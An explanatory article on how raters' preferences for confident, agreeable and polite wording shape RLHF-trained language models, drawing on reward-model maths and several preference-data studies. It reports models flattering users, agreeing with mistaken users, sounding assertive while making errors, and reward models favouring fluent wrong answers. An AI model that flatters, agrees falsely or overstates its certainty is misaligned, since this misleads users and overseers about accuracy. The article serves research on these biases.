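# Human Rater Preference for Confident, Agreeable and Polite Phrasing in Preference Data

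## How raters' choices become a model's phrasing

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that stage it can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In one common method, people called raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to write more like the answers they picked. Raters may be paid crowdworkers, experts or volunteers. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT.

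Models tuned on raters' preferences tend to compliment the question, hedge, add disclaimers, apologise, and end with a polite offer of more help, whatever the question is. Raters may like these stock phrases and reward them. Or raters may hardly care, and the phrases may come from mistakes in the statistical model that takes the raters' place during training.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference tuning as largely about style. In one example, a user panics about a presentation due the next day. A blunt answer would be to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warm one begins by acknowledging that the situation sounds stressful, then gives fairly similar advice. Lambert adds that RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check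 the answer.

### Collecting a comparison

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. Comparing answers reduces the inconsistency, though scoring each one would be simpler. Two raters may agree on which answer is better even if one gives it a seven and the other a five.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model about any task they liked. At each turn the worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

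The workers also marked how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. A rater might mark a weak preference between two answers that state the same facts in different ways, so this filter may remove some of the comparisons that most directly show preferences about phrasing.

OpenAI had published its own procedure a month earlier, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the researchers hired about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so contractors usually judged answers to other people's questions, whereas Anthropic's workers judged answers to their own. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.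 Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers had only one person label most comparisons.

Any claim about raters' taste in phrasing has to rest on many comparisons, because a single vote is almost no evidence of a mild preference. If raters choose answers with a certain phrase 55% of the time, it takes roughly 400 independent votes for that figure to be two standard errors above an even split.

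### Fitting the reward model

Raters cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so developers build a substitute. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. To connect those numbers with raters' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and Δ for the difference r(A) − r(B). Then:

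P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's lead grows. Solving for Δ gives the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

For each pair of answers, the training program uses the reward model's current scores to compute the probability of the rater's actual choice. It takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. The penalty is almost zero when the chosen answer already scores far above the rejected one, and much larger when the chosen answer scores below it.

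Take two answers with the same facts, one of which opens with "Great question!". Suppose that 100 raters compare them and 55 choose the one with the opener. The total penalty is lowest when the formula yields exactly 0.55, which requires

Δ = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

An exact reward model must therefore score the version with the opener about 0.20 higher. The gap would be 0.41 if raters chose that version 60% of the time, and 2.20 if they chose it 90% of the time.

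An effect of 0.20 is small compared with the differences that content can make. If one answer leads another by 1.0 on content alone, raters choose it 73% of the time. If the weaker answer then gets the opener, and the opener adds the same 0.20 there, raters still choose the stronger answer 69% of the time. The opener changes few choices, but it can be added to nearly any answer without making the content worse, and most improvements in content are harder to make.

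To test whether real reward models match raters' choices this closely, Bai and colleagues grouped held-out comparisons by score difference and checked how often the worker had picked the higher-scoring answer. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness data followed the logistic curve very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. This is reassuring, but it covers comparisons in general. A reward model could overrate compliments, underrate something else, and still match the curve on average.

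### Training against the scores

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no part in this step, which for InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts without any human labels. But developers can collect new comparisons from raters and repeat the process, as Bai and colleagues did about once a week.

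The score applies to the whole answer, so if a good explanation opens with a compliment, training makes both more likely. Only comparison with other answers can separate the compliment's effect on the score from the explanation's.

Left to chase the score alone, the model would drift into whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

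average score − β × KL

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The larger β is, the closer the tuned model stays to the starting model, even when moving further would increase the reward.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert presents it as a simpler way to solve the same optimisation problem. Raters' tastes can still influence the model through the comparisons.

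### Assertiveness, agreement and courtesy

Three features of phrasing are easy to confuse. Assertiveness is how sure an answer sounds, whether or not it is right. Agreement is endorsing the user's claim, opinion or self-assessment. Courtesy is politeness, warmth or praise directed at the user rather than the claim.

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics should clear up a cold, and the model answers, "I'm sorry you're feeling so rotten, and it's sensible to check first. Antibiotics will definitely not help, because a virus causes a cold." The answer is courteous and highly assertive, and it disagrees with the user. Deleting the first sentence would remove only the courtesy, and changing "will definitely not" to "probably won't" would reduce only the assertiveness. The model could instead answer only "Yes, I think they might", which agrees with the user and hedges but offers no courtesy.

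Agreement is hard to isolate. The user's claim in the antibiotics example is false, so the answer can't be changed to agree with it without also changing the facts. When a claim is false, a rater who picks the agreeing answer also picks the wrong one, perhaps without knowing it. Matters of opinion make it easier to separate agreement from accuracy.

Researchers do not always distinguish confidence, agreement and politeness in the same way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) labelled truthfulness, assertiveness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs as separate features of each answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers, two versions of one answer meant to differ in a single feature. In its sample pair for sycophancy, the user asks about the health benefits of exercise, and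 the altered version opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praises the "insightful question". The user had made no claim for the answer to agree with. The altered version adds courtesy and some extra certainty about how "perfectly" exercise suits good health.

### Where a stock phrase can enter

A model may already use a phrase before raters compare any answers. InstructGPT was first trained to imitate answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts, and a contractor who habitually opens with a pleasantry teaches the model to do the same. Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy (agreement or praise where the case calls for correction or reserve) through the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, an Anthropic model. They found that it was present from the start and concluded that earlier stages of training probably contribute to it. The starting model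 also limits what later stages can reinforce, because if it never writes a phrase, the reward model has no answers containing that phrase to score.

Raters' comparisons reflect their own taste. Taste can influence their choices most when they cannot or do not check the facts, because they then have little to judge besides how an answer reads.

Developers also tell raters what to value. InstructGPT sometimes hedged absurdly. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. They did not test this by retraining the model under different instructions.

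Another problem is reward-model error, where the reward model's preference differs from that of the raters it is meant to predict. Bharadwaj and colleagues found many such errors on their rewritten pairs. Bai and colleagues describe two answers to a question about American presidential elections. One admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the other is fluent but contains wrong numbers. Their reward models strongly favoured the fluent answer. That is a failure of honesty, but it counts as reward-model error only if raters would have chosen differently, and raters who were not checking facts might well have made the same choice.

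Finally, the strength of optimisation affects how often a model uses a rewarded phrase. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, argue that optimisation can amplify a tendency but does not create it, so the tendency must come from the reward. Strong optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a conspicuous habit in the model.

### The raters' share

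Training the same starting model twice, with the same prompts and β, would separate the raters' effect on a stock phrase from the effect of reward-model error. One run would use the actual reward model, and the other would use an exact one, whose scores reproduce the rates at which raters choose between answers. The raters' share is the increase in the phrase's frequency from the starting model to the exact run. The difference in frequency between the two runs comes from reward-model error, which may make the phrase more or less common.

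In the "Great question!" example, suppose the reward model scores a response 0.50 higher for including the opener, but the raters' choices justify only 0.20. The reward model then predicts that raters will choose the response with the opener 62% of the time, when they actually do so 55% of the time. The raters' preference accounts for 0.20 of the increase and the reward model's error for the other 0.30. The trained model's uses of the opener can't necessarily be divided in the same ratio, because an opener's frequency need not rise in proportion to its score.

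The raters' share of the influence on a model's phrasing includes the instructions they follow as well as their own taste. If a company tells raters to reward humility and they therefore pick hedged answers, a reward model that matches their choices exactly will reward hedging.

Shapira and colleagues formalize the exact reward model as the "population optimal reward", the score function that best fits the raters' choice probabilities when data are unlimited and the model can represent any function. The fit is perfect only if some set of scores could generate those probabilities. If most raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, no scores can, and the best fit is only approximate. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers still get the higher average score if the raters' lean towards agreement is large enough relative to the misfit.

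The definition also affects how to read experiments. Bharadwaj and colleagues count how often a reward model gives the altered answer the higher score, and say this rate should ideally be close to the rate at which people prefer that answer. Yet if raters choose the opener 55% of the time in every pair, an exact reward model scores it 0.20 higher in every pair, and so favours it 100% of the time. Majority votes of three raters, the study's measure of human preference, would favour it in about 57% of pairs. In this extreme case the reward model has made no error, despite the large gap between the two rates. The rates are closer when raters' preferences vary a good deal from pair to pair, but a count of wins alone still cannot establish how much the reward model has added. Measuring that requires comparing the size of the score difference with the raters' choice rate on the same pairs.

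## What three public comparison datasets reward

Companies that build language models keep most of their raters' comparisons private, but a few large datasets are public. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) checked three of them in *Feedback Forensics* to see which of forty traits raters tend to prefer. The traits include confidence, agreement and politeness, so the results for all three are on the same scale.

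Chatbot Arena is a public website where volunteers enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote. Findeis and colleagues used 10,000 English conversations collected there between June and August 2024. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, newly generated for prompts from older datasets. Two experts and two non-experts judged each pair. For PRISM, people from many backgrounds held about 8,000 conversations with models, mainly on controversial topics and questions of value, and ranked the answers.

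### Marking traits and counting wins

The raters recorded which answer they preferred, but not how the answers differed. Findeis and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the differences. For each pair and each trait, the model picks the answer that shows the trait more, or marks both or neither. Deciding which of two answers is friendlier is easier than giving each a friendliness score that stays consistent across thousands of answers.

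The marking step comes from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). In that method, a language model reads a pair and the rater's choice, then proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program merges similar rules and counts how often each one matches the raters' choices. By default, it discards any rule that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. That would remove a rule about agreeing with users who are wrong, which applies to at most 5% of pairs in these three datasets. For the main experiments in *Feedback Forensics*, the researchers wrote the list of traits themselves.

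They report three numbers for each trait. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far two sets of choices agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa compares the annotator's picks for one trait with the raters' choices, counting only relevant pairs. The annotator sees the two answers in random order, so picks unrelated to the raters' choices would match them half the time. With chance agreement at 0.5, the formula becomes κ = 2 × agreement − 1. A kappa of 0.23 for confidence therefore means that raters chose the more confident answer in about 61.5% of the pairs where one answer was more confident. A kappa of zero means an even split, and a negative kappa means that raters usually chose the answer with less of the trait.

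Researchers often estimate chance agreement from the data instead, but that would have distorted the MultiPref results. The two answers in each stored pair are not in random order, and 77% of the raters' choices were for the second answer.

Strength is kappa multiplied by relevance. One answer was more confident in 43% of the Arena pairs, so out of every 100 pairs, the more confident answer won about 26.5 and lost about 16.5. That net gain of 10 pairs is a strength of 0.10. Ranking traits by strength keeps rare ones from dominating. Offensiveness has the highest kappa of any trait in the Arena data, 0.74, but only 70 of the 10,000 pairs differ in it, so its strength is 0.005. Kappa is the better guide to how often a phrase wins when it appears.

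### Which traits win where

The table gives kappa for each trait, with relevance in brackets. The last two rows, on correctness and length, are there for comparison.

| The answer that... | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | 0.29 (22%) | 0.23 (43%) | 0.22 (44%) |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | 0.06 (14%) | −0.18 (27%) | −0.04 (36%) |
| agrees more with the user | 0.04 (4%) | 0.31 (11%) | 0.12 (11%) |
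| agrees even if the user is factually wrong | −0.36 (2%) | 0.29 (5%) | −0.08 (5%) |
| is more polite | 0.41 (34%) | 0.01 (42%) | 0.26 (58%) |
| compliments the question | 0.47 (14%) | 0.13 (17%) | 0.15 (7%) |
| refuses to answer | 0.18 (5%) | −0.75 (7%) | −0.33 (16%) |
| is more factually correct | 0.51 (14%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.51 (26%) |
| is more verbose | 0.35 (96%) | 0.16 (96%) | 0.27 (94%) |

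Confidence is the only one of the forty traits that earns about the same reward in all three datasets, and it has the smallest spread in kappa. The more confident answer won 64.5% of the relevant pairs in MultiPref, 61.5% in Arena and 61% in PRISM. The answer that admitted more limits won 41% of the time in Arena but about half the time in the other two, so admitting limits is not simply the reverse of confidence.

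The preference for politeness varies much more across the datasets. The politer answer won about 70% of the relevant pairs in MultiPref and 63% in PRISM, while Arena voters showed no preference. Answers that complimented the question won 73.5% of the time in MultiPref but only about 57% in Arena and PRISM, which is close to the 55% in the earlier "Great question!" example.

Of the three datasets, Arena shows the clearest preference for agreement. Its voters chose the more agreeable answer 65.5% of the time, and almost as often when the user was factually wrong. In MultiPref, agreeing with a mistaken user won only 32% of the time. That figure comes from only about 200 pairs, but its kappa is still far from zero given a standard error of about 0.07. The kappas of −0.08 in PRISM and 0.04 for general agreement in MultiPref are too small, with so few pairs, to distinguish from no preference.

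One explanation is that Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so an agreeable answer agrees with the voter, while MultiPref's raters judged answers to other people's prompts. This can't be the full explanation, because PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts and agreement helped much less there.

In Arena, confidence and correctness have nearly the same strength, at 0.10 and 0.11, compared with 0.16 for verbosity and −0.05 for admitting limits. Confidence comes this close to correctness partly because of its higher relevance, meaning that the annotator found more pairs that differed in confidence than in correctness. Among pairs that differed on the given trait, the more correct answer won 67.5% of the time and the more confident answer won 61.5%.

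### Checking the AI annotator

All of these figures depend on Gemini's labels. Two of the researchers checked them by labelling 101 Arena pairs for ten traits without seeing Gemini's labels. Where both Gemini's labels and the researchers' combined labels showed a difference, they favored the same answer 88% of the time on average. Agreement was 84% for confidence and 87% for politeness, but only 64% for factual correctness.

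The two researchers agreed little more than chance would predict on whether two answers differed in confidence at all (kappa 0.10). They chose the same answer in 67% of the pairs where both saw a difference, but the published agreement figures imply only three such pairs. The figures also imply that each researcher saw a difference in about 13 of the 101 pairs, whereas Gemini found one in 43% of the full Arena sample. Gemini may detect differences too slight for a person to remark on, or it may mark differences that are not there. Random marks would pull kappa towards zero, while a tendency to call the longer or more accurate answer "confident" would raise it.

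Findeis and colleagues also tried a second annotator, Claude Haiku 4.5, but only on comparisons between models, not on the raters' data. They had ten models answer 500 prompts and compared each answer with one from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Switching the annotator from Gemini to Claude changed GPT-5.1-Chat's confidence strength from −0.12 to 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's politeness strength from 0.47 to −0.22. Compliments were far more stable, with no model's strength changing by more than 0.11.

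A further run on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, with GPT-4o-mini as annotator and the expert raters' choices, gave confidence a strength of 0.21. The strength was 0.06 with Gemini as annotator on the full dataset and all the human votes. Raters rewarded confidence in both runs, but the size of the reward appears to depend a good deal on which model annotates the pairs. The similar kappas across the three datasets are therefore weaker evidence than they look, since they all come from one annotator.

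### Why a winning trait may not be a preferred one

The more confident answer has a 61.5% win rate in Arena, but the two answers in these pairs usually come from different models and differ in many ways at once. Even perfect marks would therefore not show that confidence caused the wins. If confidence alone did cause them, a reward model that matched this win rate exactly would score the more confident answer about 0.47 higher.

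*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts focus. The choice alone is equally consistent with a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet, but people rule that out because they know something about students. The Bradley-Terry model that developers use to train reward models contains no such knowledge, and treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible cause.

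Correctness could explain the apparent preference for confidence. In the Arena data, Findeis and colleagues found that the answer marked as more correct also tended to be more confident, longer and better structured. If voters cared only about correctness, which has a strength of 0.11, confidence could reach 0.10 only if nearly every pair that differed in correctness also differed in confidence, and in the same direction, which is unlikely. However, Gemini's marks for correctness are unreliable, so the true effect of correctness may be larger, and length and formatting could account for the rest of the apparent preference.

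The effect of courtesy is hard to separate from the effect of length, because a compliment or a kind opening makes an answer longer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried the most weight in people's ratings of answers, though the survey of their priorities hadn't mentioned it. When participants gave feedback in their own words, 24% asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. Some of them evidently wanted more information, so length is not always a superficial feature that raters reward by accident. When a warm answer also contains more information, raters may prefer it for the information.

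The MultiPref results may be confounded in another way. Kappa is 0.47 for compliments, 0.46 for enthusiasm, 0.45 for empathy, 0.50 for structured formatting and 0.49 for added examples. Raters may like each of these traits separately, but similar kappas could also appear if a few strong models had all five traits and raters chose those models' answers for their content.

Apologies are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Refusals often begin with "I'm sorry", and they won only 12.5% of the relevant pairs in Arena. Counting apologies in rejected answers would make apologies look unpopular even if voters only wanted the request fulfilled.

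None of these kappas measures a rater lean, which is a preference between phrasings when content is equal. Rewritten pairs come closer because they are designed to change one feature and hold the rest fixed. The correlations still matter for training because a reward model learns from the same pairs. When raters chose confident answers because they were correct, the model may learn to reward the confident wording and score it higher than raters' preference for that wording would justify.

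### Finding features without a list

Statistical controls can remove some of the confounding. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) held length constant and derived the traits from the data. They used seven datasets, including Arena and PRISM, and excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might outweigh everything else.

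Their method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each difference with about four of 32 features. To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is prominent and writes a short description. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep only features whose descriptions prove accurate on those pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in word count held constant.

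They report the change in win rate between pairs where an answer has the feature and pairs where the other answer does. If the answer with the feature wins with probability p, the change is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is also the formula for kappa when chance agreement is 0.5, so the two studies' results are roughly comparable. A change of −8 percentage points corresponds to a kappa of −0.08, or a win rate of 46%.

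The studies largely agree on tone and formatting. Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, gains 19 points in Arena, and Findeis and colleagues report a kappa of 0.24 there for structured formatting. Both studies find that Arena voters favour informal language and PRISM participants dislike it. Refusals lose in Arena in both studies, but by 31 points in one and 75 in the other. The refusal feature that Movva and colleagues found covers 16% of pairs, while Gemini marked refusals in 7%, so the feature probably includes milder cases.

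The results for confidence are harder to interpret. Among Reddit comments, where upvotes decide which answer counts as chosen, a definitive, unqualified answer gains 8 points. In HH-RLHF, the public release of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting loses 14 points. That feature covers both hedging and failing to answer, so the result doesn't show that raters would penalise a good answer for containing "I think".

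In PRISM, answers that assert definitive opinions instead of staying neutral lose 8 points, although Findeis and colleagues found a kappa of 0.22 in favour of confident statements in the same dataset. Both results could hold if PRISM's participants liked confident statements of fact but disliked a model that took sides on abortion or religion. An answer can set out several views on abortion without hedging any of them. The reward for confidence across the three datasets is therefore not evidence of a reward for strong opinions. Answers that declined to express a personal opinion on controversial topics also did badly in PRISM, losing 14 points.

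The method is less useful for studying agreement, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said, and the embeddings cover only the answers. The closest published example comes from Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, where optimistic answers that leave out criticism gain 12 points. Reddit users, by contrast, favour a critical stance.

The features also leave much of the raters' behaviour unexplained. In predicting raters' choices, they achieve on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. The figure is 93% in Arena but only 30% in HH-RLHF, so a reward model trained on HH-RLHF captures much that the named features miss.

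Movva and colleagues say that their features may not have caused raters' choices, but that a model can learn them anyway. They tested this on refusals in Arena, where raters had often chosen an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that correctly refused. They trained one reward model on the original votes and others after reversing the votes on up to 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 reversed; guessing would score 25%. Performance on other questions did not measurably decline. The original reward model had learned to score refusals low even where refusing was right, largely because of a small group of votes.

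## Confident wording and the penalty on hedges

The confident answers that won in Chatbot Arena usually differed from their rivals in many other ways too. Researchers can better isolate the effect of confidence by changing the wording themselves. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving models hidden instructions about tone.

Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. An assertive instruction told them to answer with authority, as if they knew the topic very well, while a cautious one told them to sound defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline didn't specify a tone. The models produced 1,500 outputs, and crowdworkers who couldn't see the instructions made 7,200 annotations. One group scored each answer's overall quality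 from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and another rated assertiveness and complexity.

### Errors that raters miss

The three researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the task.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
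| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in the baseline, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

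That difference between cautious and baseline answers could easily be due to chance. The 300 checks were spread over five versions, about 60 each, so the researchers' percentages correspond to roughly 6 wrong answers among the cautious ones, 12 in the baseline and 14 among the assertive ones. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%, although the researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

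The instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Judging by their pay, a typical worker spent under three minutes on a pair of answers, so many probably did little checking. But they also missed errors that needed no search, such as a summary that misrepresents the news article on the same screen. Crowdworkers reported this kind of error in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Unlike assertiveness, the complexity of the language made no significant difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

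Even the factual errors that raters notice lower an answer's score only a little. In an earlier round with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues compared quality scores from one group of crowdworkers with errors marked by another. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

### Whether assertiveness raises the score

Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation doesn't establish which influences the other. Raters may score an answer highly because it sounds sure, but a model may also write more firmly when it has a good answer. Raters may also call an answer assertive because it impressed them. The wording of the rating question made this more likely, because raters had to judge how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and people tend to find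 good answers persuasive.

An attention check in the earlier round shows how one judgement can affect another. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is off topic but no less accurate. Crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in these answers, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

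The hidden instructions are better causal evidence than the correlation because the researchers chose them before the model wrote anything. Quality scores were slightly higher under the assertive instruction than in the baseline, and lowest under the cautious one. However, the instructions changed more than tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain regular gin. A rater might mark this reply down because it lacks the recipe, not because it sounds cautious. The experiment is strong evidence that assertive wording hides errors, but weaker evidence that raters prefer the wording itself.

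Hosking and colleagues also found that, at a given level of quality, answers from Llama 2 13B Chat sounded the most assertive of the models they compared, and answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded the least assertive. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF on answers the model wrote during training, whereas Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores. The researchers call the difference preliminary evidence that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than quality. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models come from different companies and differ greatly in size. A model that is assertive on average can also still give disclaimers. With no tone instruction, Llama 2 answered the sloe gin question by warning about the law and toxic ingredients.

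### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched existing comparisons for phrases they had compiled: 105 hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and 76 strengtheners, which mark certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". The comparisons came from four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

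Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones. Both differences are statistically significant but small. These rates imply that raters chose answers containing a hedge about 47% of the time and answers containing a strengthener about 48% of the time.

When Zhou and colleagues compared the categories pair by pair, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text, which contains neither hedges nor strengtheners, and 8% less often than strengthened text. If the 9% is a ratio, hedged text won about 47.6% of its comparisons with plain text, and a reward model that fit this rate exactly would score it about 0.09 lower. If the 9% is a gap in percentage points, hedged text won 45.5%, and the model would score it about 0.18 lower. Both differences are smaller than the 0.20 advantage of "Great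 question!" in the earlier example.

Even this small difference may not come entirely from the wording. Like the uncertainty feature that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, a phrase search can't distinguish hedging from failing to answer. Zhou and colleagues also built their phrase lists from models' answers to multiple-choice questions, which read differently from summaries or conversations. One of the four datasets has "Synthetic" in its name, so its choices may not all come from people.

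### A taste for certainty or a dislike of hedges

Raters chose plain text 9% more often than text strengthened with expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty. However, raters chose plain text over hedged text by the same margin, so they might slightly dislike any remark about how sure the speaker is. The best evidence that they specifically dislike hedges is that they also chose strengthened text over hedged text.

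Strengtheners may also do badly because of their phrasing. The psychology paper *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) reports that first-person expressions of certainty are less credible than impersonal ones, and many of the strengtheners that Zhou and colleagues studied use the first person.

A plain statement may also sound certain on its own. To test this, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine playing a trivia game about little-known capitals with an AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw only the opening of Marvin's answer, such as "I believe it's...", so only the wording could influence them. They then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

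They relied on plain openings 86.3% of the time, strengthened ones 89.4% and hedged ones 9.5%. Compared with a plain opening, a strengthener raised reliance by only about three percentage points, while a hedge lowered it by about 77. Someone who likes certainty therefore has little reason to prefer "I'm sure it's Nouakchott" to "It's Nouakchott". The datasets are evidence against a preference for strengtheners, but raters may still like answers that sound sure. This would also fit the reward for confidence that Findeis and colleagues found, if their AI annotator counted plain answers as more confident than hedged ones.

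Reliance on hedged answers varied widely around the average. Participants relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, but on "I believe it's" 64% of the time. They relied on "I'm fairly certain it's" at the same 64% rate, even though it mentions certainty. With 25 participants, one person's decision changes each figure by four percentage points, but the gap between the strong and mild hedges is 60 points.

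Participants who chose to look something up did not necessarily dislike the answer. In an interactive version of the game, participants found out after each of 50 rounds whether their decision had been right. When Marvin hedged only wrong answers and used strengtheners only for correct ones, participants learned within about 20 rounds to follow the wording almost perfectly. They averaged 97% accuracy overall, though the researchers had removed the weakest fifth of participants to exclude spammers. The hedges were useful because participants could use them to decide when to check. A rater who doesn't know the facts and gets no feedback after choosing can't learn in this way whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

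Early overconfidence hurt later performance in the same game. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and averaged 86% in the later rounds, where the wording matched the facts. Participants who instead saw five hedged correct answers averaged 98% in those later rounds.

### A small lean and a large score gap

The OpenAssistant reward model gave plain statements a much larger advantage over hedged ones than the raters had. Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capitals, using 30 ways of introducing an answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The order is consistent with the raters' choices, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements implies that raters would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, raters preferred plain text to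 hedged text only about 52% to 55% of the time.

The two figures come from different texts, so the difference between them may not be reward-model error. "I think" is a small part of a long explanation, but "I'm not sure, maybe" makes up most of a one-line answer about a capital, and raters might reject such an answer nearly every time. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores with participants' reliance, but they did not ask raters to choose between the same one-line answers. Reliance and reward clearly differ for strengtheners, which people trusted slightly more than plain statements but the reward model scored 3.2 points lower.

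The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. They asked each model multiple-choice questions, often instructing it to express its certainty. In both the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the base models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the models tuned with RLHF did the reverse. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, still used more hedges. This suggests the pattern reversed during RLHF, at least in the GPT-3 family. The Llama 2 comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, because the tuned models had gone through both.

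RLHF could encourage strengtheners even though raters slightly prefer plain text, because a prompt that asks for a statement of certainty discourages plain answers and leaves the model to choose between a strengthener and a hedge. On the OpenAssistant scores, strengtheners lead hedges by about 2.7. If the companies' own reward models had similar preferences, a penalty on hedges alone could explain the reversal. Across the nine publicly available models in the study, which the researchers queried in 2023, 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong. The reversal did not occur in Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, two of the smaller models, which still hedged more often than they expressed certainty.

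### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists studied people's preference for confident advisers long before chatbots. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

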